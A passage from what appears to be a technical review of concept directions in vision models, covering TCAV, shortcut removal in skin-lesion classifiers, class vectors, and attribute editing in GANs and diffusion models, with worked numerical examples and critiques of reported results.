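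$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}s = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -\rho \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first dataset gives the weights $(1, -0.8)$ and the second gives $(1, 0.8)$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{1 - 0.64}{1 + 0.64} \approx 0.22,$$

an angle of about 77 degrees. The network is the same in both cases, sofas have exactly the same effect on it, and the difference of means is $(1, 0)$ both times.

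Both classifiers also work well on their own datasets. If the noise is normally distributed, each has an AUC of about 88%, compared with 76% for the difference of means. The example therefore reproduces the pattern of high AUCs and a low cosine that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. But each classifier's AUC falls to about 66% on the other dataset's images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, and Pahde and colleagues prove that correlated noise tilts its weights in the same way. A penalty on large weights can reduce the tilt. But Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest AUC on the tuning images, and in the example the tilted vector has the higher AUC.

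How much of the disagreement this explains is unknown. Some of it may be sampling error, which a researcher could measure by fitting each vector twice on separate halves of one dataset. Some may also reflect a real difference in how the concept is encoded in the two datasets. Sonthalia and colleagues found that in image encoders, the direction of a change such as "two" to "three" often fails to carry over from one kind of image to another. Comparing the difference of means from ADE20k with the one from Pascal would help narrow down the cause. If the two agreed closely, the encoding would be much the same in both datasets and the low cosines would come from the classifiers. If they also disagreed, the cause could be a different encoding or different confounders, since confounders shift the means too.

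### Reading a concept and writing it

The vector $(1, -0.8)$ is a good way to read whether a sofa is present, and a poor way to write a sofa into the activations. It is a decoding direction, and Doumanoglou and colleagues show how an edit combines it with the encoding direction. Let $w$ be the decoding direction and $s$ the encoding direction, scaled so that $w \cdot s = 1$. To bring the concept's value in an activation vector $x$ up to a target $t$, compute

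$$x' = x + (t - w \cdot x)\, s.$$

The decoding direction measures how much of the concept is missing, and the edit adds that amount along the encoding direction.

For example, let $x = (0.2, 0.5)$ and $w = (1, -0.8)$, so the classifier's value is $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$. To raise it to 1, we can add $1.2s$, where $s = (1, 0)$. This gives $(1.4, 0.5)$ and leaves the second unit, which responds to lamps, unchanged. Moving along $w$ until the value is 1 gives about $(0.93, -0.09)$ and removes most of the lamp signal. Both results score 1, so we can't tell from the score that the second edit also removed a lamp.

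The distinction also matters for TCAV, which measures how a class score changes for a small step along the concept vector. Suppose a class score depends only on the lamp unit, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$ for every image and sofas have no effect on it. The first dataset's classifier gives a sensitivity of $-0.8$ and a TCAV score of 0, while the second's gives a sensitivity of $+0.8$ and a TCAV score of 1. Two researchers using these datasets would therefore report opposite effects of sofas on the class, when the true effect is zero.

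Pahde and colleagues demonstrated this in a similar two-dimensional case. As they rotated the noise, the classifier's vector gave a varying sensitivity to a concept that had no effect, while the difference of means always gave zero. They also tested networks trained on computer-generated birds, in which a single body part, such as the wing, determined each class. The networks had to use that part, so its TCAV score should have been far from the neutral 0.5. On two of three networks, the difference of means gave the most extreme score possible and the classifiers fell short. On the third, every method gave the extreme score. (The next section covers their tests on correcting a model.)

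A decoding direction is still the better choice for detecting a concept, and it can be converted. Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the pattern that goes with them:

$$s \propto \Sigma w.$$

In the sofa example, $\Sigma w$ is $(0.36, 0)$ for both datasets, so the conversion gives the same direction for two vectors whose cosine is 0.22. The conversion returns the pattern of whatever the classifier detects, so if the classifier partly detects living rooms, the converted vector will partly represent living rooms too.

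The difference of means also has a weakness when concepts exclude each other. If an image patch shows either a car or a tree, the patches without cars contain more trees, so subtracting their average activation also subtracts some of the direction for trees. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only patches that contain the concept and measuring how the activations change as the concept's value rises. On synthetic data with known encoding directions, this method recovered the directions perfectly when the concept's true values were available, while using all the patches was less reliable.

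They also tried their method on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the same kind of network and training data that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. They gradually altered images to raise a concept's value along the decoding direction, and recorded which way the activations moved. For about 90% of the direction pairs, the movement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the estimated encoding direction. This is good evidence that the two directions in a pair belong together, but not that either is named correctly.

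### Hard concepts and long lists

A probe dataset also determines which concepts an explanation can use, and many of the available concepts may be poor choices. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts in Broden, a larger collection that includes both ADE20k and Pascal. They measured how well a network could learn each concept using average precision, which is high when the top-ranked images contain the concept, and adjusted it for frequency to compare rare and common concepts. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The 32 concepts in the cosine experiment had high AUCs partly because they were common, and AUC is also more lenient than average precision when a concept is rare.

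One existing method explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to recognise than bathrooms, with scores from 39.9% for toilets down to 9.6% for screen doors, compared with 43.3% for bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such explanations are doubtful, because a network presumably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first recognising something harder.

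I find this only partly convincing as an argument about any single class, since several weak cues can add up to a strong one.

The comparison is also uneven because the network was trained specifically on the scene classes, while some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. A low score may therefore mean that the dataset has too few examples of a concept. A vector fitted to so few examples is weak evidence about the network.

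Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can use. They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave most of them a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph. A formula turned the ticks into scores for four scene classes, and participants guessed which class the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images per class and no concepts.

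When the list grew from 8 concepts to 32, the share of present concepts that people found fell from 71.7% to 56.8%, and their median time per image rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds. The formula's predictions from their ticks were right about 64% of the time for every list length, although perfect ticking would have made them right every time. The group with example images guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds. The gap of about four points between the two accuracies could easily be chance, because most groups had 25 people and individuals differed widely.

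When participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The paper sets an upper limit of 32 concepts, whereas existing methods use hundreds or more. This limit is based more on participants' preferences than on any sudden drop in performance, since nobody did the ticking task with more than 32 concepts. The result also implies that when people label concepts from a long checklist, many labels will be missing.

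### What a probe dataset has to match

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they offer a check that needs no concept labels. They erased the scene classifier's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's own predictions. The original layer would reproduce them perfectly, so any shortfall reflects information missing from the probe images. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with images much like its training data. Pascal has half as many images as ADE20k, which may explain some of its shortfall.

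A concept's base rate is the share of images that contain it. Dogs appear in about 100 ADE20k images, or 0.5%, and in about 1,200 Pascal images. A low base rate makes the vector noisier. A concept that appears in one image out of 200 can also do little to improve predictions, so a method that builds short lists of concepts will tend to omit it. The base rates of other concepts also matter because they determine what the contrast images contain. In Pascal, for example, many of the images without sofas contain dogs.

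Beards and neckties in CelebA both occur mostly in pictures of men, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* reports that their vectors point in similar directions. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that, in tests of a classifier, a concept the network never used can look important because it is correlated with one the network did use. If a concept's correlations with other concepts differ between the probe dataset and the training data, its vector may include associations that were absent from the training data.

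However, matching the attributes that occur with a concept does not isolate it. If neckties go with beards in the training data, a probe dataset that matches it will have the same correlation, and the difference of means for "necktie" will include some of the direction for "beard". Separating the two still requires balancing the data, as White did with smiles and sex, and this requires a label for every correlated attribute. ADE20k and Pascal label objects and parts, so they offer no direct way to balance how closely the camera frames a scene, one of the most visible differences between their bedroom images.

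## Removing a shortcut from a classifier

An inaccurate concept direction does the most harm when someone uses it to change a network. One such change is removing a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, contains a well-known example. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes melanoma classifiers that treated a plaster (band-aid) as evidence against cancer, because plasters had appeared only next to benign lesions in the training data. Such a classifier could miss a melanoma because of a plaster beside it.

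Cleaning the photographs and retraining takes a lot of manual work and computing time. A concept direction makes it possible to correct the trained network instead.

### From labels to a correction

The basic procedure comes from Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.) Someone marks which photographs contain the artefact. The researcher chooses a layer and estimates the artefact's direction $v$ there, scaled to length one. Let $z$ be the average activation of the photographs without the artefact. The correction replaces every activation vector $a$ with

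$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\, v.$$

The bracket measures how far the image lies from the average clean image along $v$, and the formula removes that difference. The later layers compute the class scores from $a'$, so this projection needs no further training.

For example, suppose a plaster raises a layer's first unit by 2, an irregular border raises the second, and the average for clean images is $z = (0, 1)$. A photograph with a plaster and a very irregular border has $a = (2, 3)$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the projection gives $(0, 3)$, which removes the plaster and keeps the border. With the inaccurate direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, the projection gives $(-0.24, 1.32)$, which removes most of the evidence of an irregular border. This direction also changes a photograph without a plaster, from $(0, 3)$ to $(-0.96, 2.28)$.

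The other main correction fine-tunes the network. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \big(\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $h$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The product inside the bracket is the sensitivity that TCAV counts, and training pushes it towards zero. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen, because otherwise the artefact's direction could move during training and $v$ would go out of date. The penalty can also apply to a single class's score, which leaves the other classes free to use the concept.

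### How much the estimate matters

In the version of *Navigating Neural Space* published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Pahde and colleagues tested how the choice of estimator affects the correction. A linear classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their alternative predicts the activations from the label, by choosing the vectors $u$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert a(x_i) - t_i u - b \rVert^2,$$

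where $t_i$ is the label. With yes-or-no labels, the solution $u$ points along the difference of means.

They planted two shortcuts by printing timestamps on 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019 and, in a collection of 12,611 hand X-rays, brightening 20% of those in one of five age groups. The true direction is the change in activations when the artefact is added to an image. The difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifiers' normals were. In a similar test on the network VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues measured each method's cosine with the average change, which was over 0.9 for the difference of means and under 0.6 for the classifiers.

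The difference of means was also more robust to labelling errors. When Pahde and colleagues mislabelled more and more clean images as having the artefact, it stayed accurate, while the classifiers' directions quickly became less accurate. This is expected because randomly mislabelled clean images shorten the difference of means but, on average, do not change its direction.

Better data also helped. Bareeva and colleagues estimated directions in a ResNet-18 from ordinary labelled images and from matched pairs, made by adding the artefact to clean images. Pairs raised the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction from 0.56 to 0.82 for a green box in pictures of birds, and from 0.47 to 0.62 for light reflections on skin. The cosine for the classifier's direction never exceeded 0.34, even with pairs. The comparison somewhat favours matched pairs, because the true direction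 came from pairs of the same sort.

Pahde and colleagues tested the correction itself by fine-tuning four networks with the penalty and measuring their accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact. The artefacts included real plasters, which they cut out of some photographs and pasted onto others. Each cell below gives the accuracy (%) without correction, then with the best of four classifier-fitted directions, then with the difference of means.

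| Network | Timestamp | Brightness | Plaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 28 / 37 / 69 | 50 / 70 / 75 | 75 / 78 / 79 |
| ResNet-50 | 51 / 69 / 71 | 48 / 55 / 59 | 82 / 83 / 83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55 / 67 / 72 | 46 / 75 / 75 | 83 / 83 / 83 |
| Vision Transformer | 67 / 72 / 73 | 38 / 62 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 82 |

The difference of means did as well or better in every case but one, though the gap was very large only for VGG-16 with the timestamp. In that case, the share of the explanation heatmap on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. The choice of direction hardly mattered with real plasters, which lowered the uncorrected networks' accuracy by only 5 to 8 points. The correction recovered at most 4 of those points. The strong evidence for these corrections therefore comes from shortcuts that the researchers added themselves.

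### Damage to features that resemble the artefact

The projection leaves clean images unchanged only if they do not vary along $v$. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since it requires every other concept's direction to be orthogonal to the artefact's.

Bareeva and colleagues found that clean skin photographs varied considerably along the direction for "reflection", and that those with pale skin or white patches scored high on it. Projecting out the directions for reflections, plasters and skin markers reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 79.5% to 63.8% in VGG-16, from 83.3% to 61.0% in ResNet-18, and from 85.3% to 51.5% in EfficientNet-B0. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which drops when a classifier misses the rarer diagnoses, fell from 82.0 to 8.5, so the corrected network was probably giving almost every photograph the most common diagnosis.

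Their remedy is to classify the photograph as usual first, then apply the projection only if the network predicts a class associated with an artefact and a separate detector finds that artefact. The later layers then run again on the corrected activations. This brought accuracy on clean photographs back to 79.2%, 83.0% and 84.4%.

The conditional projection fails when its conditions miss an artefact. When every test photograph had an artificial reflection, VGG-16 scored 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with the unconditional projection and 27.4% with the conditional one. The conditional projection can also remove useful features from photographs that contain a real artefact. On such photographs, it reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 83.9% to 58.9%, though the other two networks did not get worse. Some loss is to be expected, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer on photographs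 from the same collection.

Fine-tuning with the penalty did less damage, perhaps because the later layers can adapt. Dreyer and colleagues compared it with the projection and two other corrections on three networks and four datasets. In all 12 combinations, the penalty gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy on images with the artefact. One combination tested EfficientNet-B0 on skin photographs, where the artefact was a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The projection reduced its accuracy on clean photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%, while the penalty reduced it to 78.7%, a loss of 5.5 points that could still matter in a medical product.

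Restricting the penalty to one class avoids some of this damage. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and then removed the resulting shortcut from the network. Corrections that applied to all classes made the network worse at recognising related things such as digital clocks, but penalising only the score for "tench" did not.

### What one direction leaves behind

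A projection removes one direction, but an artefact may occupy several. Suppose light plasters add $(1, 0)$ to the activations and dark ones add $(0, 1)$, both are equally common, and clean images sit at $(0, 0)$. The difference between the plaster mean and the clean mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Projecting it out moves the light plasters to $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the dark ones to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Neither group matches the clean images, so later layers can still detect a plaster.

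Bareeva and colleagues concluded from their results that suppressing a single direction may not be enough. When every photograph had a reflection, the reflection's share of ResNet-18's explanation heatmap fell only from 23.9% to 19.0% after the projection.

The choice of layer may matter too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an image and on a copy without some cue, such as the background behind a bird. They then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. This largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but not in later ones, because by then the effect had spread beyond that location. The result applies only indirectly to removing a direction, since they replaced activations in one region and a projection can act on a whole layer at once. It is still a reason for caution about corrections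 made near the output, like those of Pahde and colleagues.

### Finding and labelling the artefact

All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the plasters. Anders and colleagues look for unknown artefacts by computing a heatmap for each image in a class and clustering the heatmaps. A cluster far from the rest may mean that the network recognises some images by an unusual feature. In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks. The method can miss things, though. In a test with coloured digits, the clusters gave no sign of a problem for the digit 8, although colouring other digits the same way often made the network mistake them for an 8. (A generator trained to explain a classifier can also reveal unknown artefacts, as a later section describes.)

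Once someone has found a few examples, the direction can speed up the labelling. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, fit a first direction to a small set, rank all the other images by $v \cdot a(x)$, and show the top of the list to a person, who corrects the labels. They then fit the direction again. This saves a lot of searching, but if the first examples are all beige plasters, transparent ones may stay far down the list. *SpurCon* (2026) uses a pretrained image encoder to predict the artefact labels from a few examples marked by experts.

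*S²COPE* (2026) needs even less guidance to find an artefact. Its model generated descriptions such as "green circular patch" for 29,967 skin photographs without being told that coloured patches were a problem. The method used labels for the patches only to choose which groups of descriptions to filter out. The filter found 83.4% of the photographs with artefacts, and 95.5% of the photographs it flagged had one.

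The filtering and retraining weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. Inserting patches into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had previously classified correctly caused errors 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% of the time after it.

Correcting a classifier may not require many examples if they are well matched. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reduced a classifier's reliance on the same patches with only 10 cleaned photographs. People had covered each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

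### Class vectors

A classifier's training data already has class labels, so a method that needed only those would avoid the labelling problem. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, start from such labels. They run the images of a class $c$ through a network before and after fine-tuning, and subtract the average last-layer representations:

$$\kappa_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\big[f_{\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\big[f_{\text{before}}(x)\big].$$

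The class vector $\kappa_c$ describes how fine-tuning moved that class's representations. An editor can add a multiple of it to an image's representation while the network runs, but only if the representation is similar enough to the class average. This condition protects other classes, much like the conditional projection does. Alternatively, a short round of training can build the shift into the weights.

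To make a network forget a class, Kim and Do add $-1.5\,\kappa_c$. On satellite images, this reduced a Vision Transformer's accuracy on the forgotten class from 99.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. The edit worked less well on a dataset of textures, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 13.5% on the forgotten class and from 82.3% to 78.1% on the others. Even when accuracy falls to 0%, the information about the class may still be in the network, particularly if the edit happens after the last layer of the encoder.

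Two other tasks involved shortcuts. One was snow, which led networks to mistake ordinary vehicles for snowploughs. The other was written text, such as the word "iPod" on another object, which can make a network label the object as an iPod. Results for three versions of the Vision Transformer were as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Before | Shifted representation | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
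| Objects in snow | 55.2 / 53.4 / 60.2 | 69.7 / 72.2 / 71.3 | 72.7 / 76.2 / 78.3 |
| Objects with text | 48.9 / 76.7 / 38.9 | 88.9 / 98.9 / 93.3 | 98.9 / 99.0 / 93.3 |

The gains are large, but the tests were small. The snow test used seven classes of 20 images, and the text test used six classes of 15. A rival method that trains the network to match clean images did nearly as well in several cases. It reached 72.0%, 73.9% and 74.6% on snow, for example.

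Class labels were enough to forget a class, but not to remove these shortcuts. For text, Kim and Do subtract the class vector of the clean images from that of the images with text. Writing $\mu$ for an average representation, this equals

$$\big(\mu_{\text{after}}^{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{after}}^{\text{clean}}\big) - \big(\mu_{\text{before}}^{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{before}}^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

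The first bracket is the ordinary difference of means for "has text on it". The second is the same difference in the earlier network, which for these two tasks was an untrained one. The editor therefore still needs images with and without the shortcut. These are easy to make for text, because adding a word to a photograph gives a matched pair. For snow, Kim and Do used a few outside photographs of the same kind of object, which can differ in much more than the snow.

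## Editing generated faces with labels from an attribute classifier

A generator can produce as many pictures as a researcher wants, each with a known latent code, but the pictures have no labels. Shen and colleagues labeled them with an attribute classifier, which scored each face for properties such as smiling. Their method, InterFaceGAN, uses these scores to find a direction for each property in the latent space of a trained face generator, without changing the generator.

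### From random codes to a direction

The main generator was PGGAN, trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the CelebA photographs. Its codes are lists of 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A longer paper, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), describes each step of the method in detail.

The researchers first trained the attribute classifier, a ResNet-50, on CelebA's labels for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also located five points on each face, which showed whether the head was turned left or right. They then drew 500,000 latent codes, generated a face from each and scored it with the classifier. They needed a large sample partly because few of PGGAN's faces wear glasses.

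For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, because the attribute classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two sets by the widest possible margin, on the latent codes of 14,000 of these faces and tested it on the other 6,000. Because its inputs are codes rather than pictures, the normal $n$ to its boundary is a direction in latent space. To edit a face with code $z$, they generated a new picture from $z + \alpha n$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

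The boundaries agreed with the attribute classifier's labels at the following rates (%):

| Codes tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 with confident scores | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| The other 480,000 | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The first row shows that a flat boundary separates the extreme cases well. The second row is harder to interpret, because a disagreement can mean that either the boundary or the label is wrong. The eyeglasses figure is especially weak evidence, because if glasses are rare, a rule that never predicted them could also score 80%.

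The edited pictures are better evidence, because moving along the pose direction turned the head gradually, even though the pose labels only distinguished left from right. It also produced profile views, which are scarce in the training photographs.

### Errors that come with the labels

People labelled the CelebA photographs, a classifier learned from their labels, and that classifier scored generated faces. A systematic error at any of these stages biases the direction found from those scores.

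Suppose the classifier's score is a linear function of the code, $w \cdot z$. With standard normal codes, the components of the code orthogonal to $w$ are independent of the score, so the high-scoring and low-scoring groups differ on average only along $w$. The difference of means and the best linear classifier therefore both give the direction $w$. These two estimators gave very different directions inside image classifiers, but they match here because the codes have no correlated noise.

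However, $w$ is the direction that raises the classifier's score, and that score may depend on more than the intended attribute. Suppose the first coordinate of the code controls age and the second independently controls glasses. If the classifier's score for "old" also rises slightly with glasses, say as $z_1 + 0.3 z_2$, then the direction for "old" is $(1, 0.3)$, and making a face older also moves it slightly toward having glasses. Keeping only the examples with the most confident scores reduces random errors but does not correct this bias.

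A person can also supply the labels. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary in the same way, and found a "quality" direction. Moving codes along this direction repaired visible defects in the examples they show, though they did not measure how often this works. Using an attribute classifier saves this labour but limits the method to attributes that somebody has already defined and labelled, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

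Errors do more harm when a classifier guides the edit. One later method trains a network to change latent codes until a classifier of those codes detects the desired attribute. *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on pictures of handwritten digits, where the edit was supposed to add one digit. At a strength where the latent classifier counted every edit as a success, a separate image classifier found the extra digit in only 32% of pictures that began with one digit, 31% of those with two and 64% of those with three. Many of the edits had changed the latent classifier's output without changing the picture.

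This happened because the method penalises large edits, and finding a small change that flips a classifier's prediction is the standard way to fool it. Without the penalty, edits to faces became unrealistic. InterFaceGAN is probably less vulnerable because it fits one direction to thousands of codes rather than searching for a change that flips a prediction.

Doubinsky and colleagues propose moving the codes that lack an attribute towards the distribution of codes that have it, while keeping the total squared distance they move small. When the attribute was a digit, their edits added it in 90%, 95% and 99% of cases. The method still needs labelled examples, and for faces they used 30,000 labelled photographs.

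### How far a face can move

If $n$ has length one and $z$ is standard normal, then $n \cdot z$ is also standard normal. A random code therefore has less than one chance in a million of lying more than 5 from the boundary, which is the limit Shen and colleagues use. Beyond that limit, the generator receives the kind of code that almost never occurred in training, and the face stops looking like the same person.

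Identity begins to change well before that. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less alike. In PGGAN the difference was 0.24 for smile, 0.53 for age and 0.61 for gender. StyleGAN, a later generator, first converts $z$ into a second code in a space called $\mathcal{W}$, where codes need not follow a normal distribution. Edits in $\mathcal{W}$ preserved identity better, with differences of 0.21, 0.28 and 0.40.

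Editing a real photograph requires a latent code that reproduces it. Searching for this code took about three minutes per picture, while a network trained to predict it took under a tenth of a second but lost more detail. PGGAN also tended to generate a Western face when the photograph showed an East Asian person, so the identity had changed before any editing began.

Shen and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this search. For each of several attributes, they generated 10,000 faces with edited copies and trained an ordinary image-to-image network on the pairs. A direction learned from labelled examples can thus produce many matched pairs, although the two faces in a pair also differ in everything else that the direction changes.

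### Age, eyeglasses and projection

For standard normal codes, the correlation between the linear scores $n_1 \cdot z$ and $n_2 \cdot z$ equals $n_1 \cdot n_2$, the cosine between the two directions. In PGGAN this cosine was 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. The attribute classifier's scores for the generated faces had similar correlations (0.35, 0.42 and 0.47, respectively), as did its scores for the real training photographs. Much of the entanglement therefore appears to come from the generator's training data, as the classifier labels it.

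To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract from $n_1$ its projection onto $n_2$:

$$n_{1 \perp 2} = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2.$$

For example, let $n_1 = (1, 0)$ be the direction for age and $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ the direction for glasses. Their dot product is 0.6, so the new direction is

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

The new direction's dot product with $n_2$ is $0.384 - 0.384 = 0$, so moving along it leaves the linear score for glasses unchanged. But it also has a weaker effect on age. Scaled to length one, it is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and a unit step along it raises the age score by 0.8 instead of 1. The code has to move 1.25 times as far for the same change in age, which brings it closer to the region where faces break down.

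The guarantee covers only the linear score $n_2 \cdot z$, but whether glasses appear depends on the generator, which is not linear. Suppose the generator draws glasses whenever the second coordinate of the code exceeds 1 or the first coordinate, for age, exceeds 2. Few random codes have a first coordinate that high, so the difference of means for glasses lies only about 11 degrees from $(0, 1)$. Projecting it out of the age direction $(1, 0)$ gives roughly $(0.98, -0.19)$. Moving 2.5 units along this direction from $(0, 0)$ leads to $(2.45, -0.47)$. The generator draws glasses there because the first coordinate exceeds 2, even though the linear score for glasses is still zero.

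Shen and colleagues found much the same in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space, where ageing a face also added glasses even though the directions for age and glasses were almost at right angles. There was almost nothing for the projection to subtract, so it could not separate the two attributes. The projection did work in the original space of codes $z$, at least in the pictures they show.

Entanglement can also be lopsided, which the cosine between two directions can't capture because it is the same whichever direction comes first. When Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 PGGAN faces and scored them again, moving along the age direction raised the glasses score by 0.08, while moving along the glasses direction raised the age score by 0.19. The glasses edit also raised the "male" score by 0.37, more than it raised the glasses score (0.24).

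### Directions inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no single compact code like a GAN's. Researchers can instead use the noisy image it starts from, $x_T$, or h-space as the code. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) studied h-space in detail in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shortly after other researchers introduced it.

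At each denoising step, the model runs a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid and then expands it again. The activations at the narrowest point, taken over all the steps, form h-space. Haas and colleagues used a model that generates 256 by 256 pixel images, and its narrowest layer is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 channels. Swapping these activations between two faces also swapped high-level properties such as gender, but not the backgrounds.

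Haas and colleagues took the difference between the mean of generated images with an attribute and the mean of those without it. For a smile, a few labelled examples were enough in h-space, while the noisy images $x_T$ required more than 200. This comparison is based on example pictures of one attribute.

To find directions for many attributes at once, Haas and colleagues labeled generated faces automatically, as InterFaceGAN did. A classifier scored the faces for CelebA's 40 attributes, and another network estimated head pose. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring faces as positive and negative examples. The resulting directions again mixed attributes, so they again used projection, this time removing several directions together. They then measured the edits with CLIP, comparing each picture with phrases such as "a person wearing glasses". The table shows how much each edit changed each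 score.

| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, projected | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, projected | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection mostly fixed this, but it raised the effect on "hat" from 0.14 to 0.36. For the age edit, projection sharply reduced the effect on gender but barely changed the effect on glasses, even though the projected direction is exactly at right angles to the glasses direction. CLIP may account for some of the remaining leakage, since it could associate glasses with old age.

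### Concept Sliders

Text-to-image models made it possible to replace labels with words. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) train a small add-on to a diffusion model for each concept, such as age, and a user can turn its strength up or down. The add-on, a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds $\alpha BA$ to a layer's weight matrix, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\alpha$ is the slider's setting. A slider is therefore a direction in the model's weight space rather than in its latent or activation space.

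For a text slider, the training data consists of opposing prompts. Let $\epsilon(x, c)$ be the noise that the original model predicts in a noisy image $x$ given the prompt $c$. Training pushes the adapted model's prediction for a target prompt $c_t$, such as "person", towards

$$\epsilon(x, c_t) + \eta \sum_{p} \Big(\epsilon\big(x, (c_+, p)\big) - \epsilon\big(x, (c_-, p)\big)\Big),$$

where $c_+$ could be "old person" and $c_-$ "young person", and $\eta$ sets the strength. Each $p$ is a property to preserve, such as the name of a race, and it appears in both prompts of a pair. This does with words what White did by duplicating photographs to balance smiles and sex.

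With balancing, the age slider changed the apparent race or gender in 10% of 2,500 images, compared with 36% without it. Leaving out the low-rank restriction gave a rate of 19%. Someone still has to list the properties to preserve, and Gandikota and colleagues would prefer to choose them automatically.

For concepts that are hard to put into words, the method accepts pairs of pictures. Training applies the add-on with a negative sign to the "before" picture and a positive sign to the "after" picture, so the properties they share should mostly cancel. A slider for eye size increased the average visible area of the eyes 2.75-fold. To make pairs for details such as the width of one side of the face, Gandikota and colleagues adjusted single units inside a StyleGAN generator and saved the pictures, from which the diffusion model learned the same controls.

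A slider can also use distinctions the model has already learned. One slider trained to favour "realistic hands, five fingers" over "poorly drawn hands" reduced the share of pictures that raters judged to have distorted hands from 62% to 22%, with 150 pictures in each group. Like the quality direction in PGGAN, it corrected a fault without retraining the generator.

Developers have since used sliders to make training data. *VIBE* (2026) describes an image editor trained partly on image pairs made with sliders for age, surprise, weight and muscularity. Its developers kept gender fixed in every pair and, for sliders other than age, allowed apparent age to change by at most three years. These restrictions limit unintended changes to other attributes, which the editor could otherwise have learned as part of the edit.

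### Attribute control in diffusion transformers

Many newer image models, including the FLUX family, use a transformer instead of a U-Net. The transformer has no narrow middle layer, so it has no direct equivalent of h-space. These models can also follow instructions such as "make her look older" without a separately fitted direction. Such instructions don't precisely set the strength of the edit, and most recent work tries to add that control.

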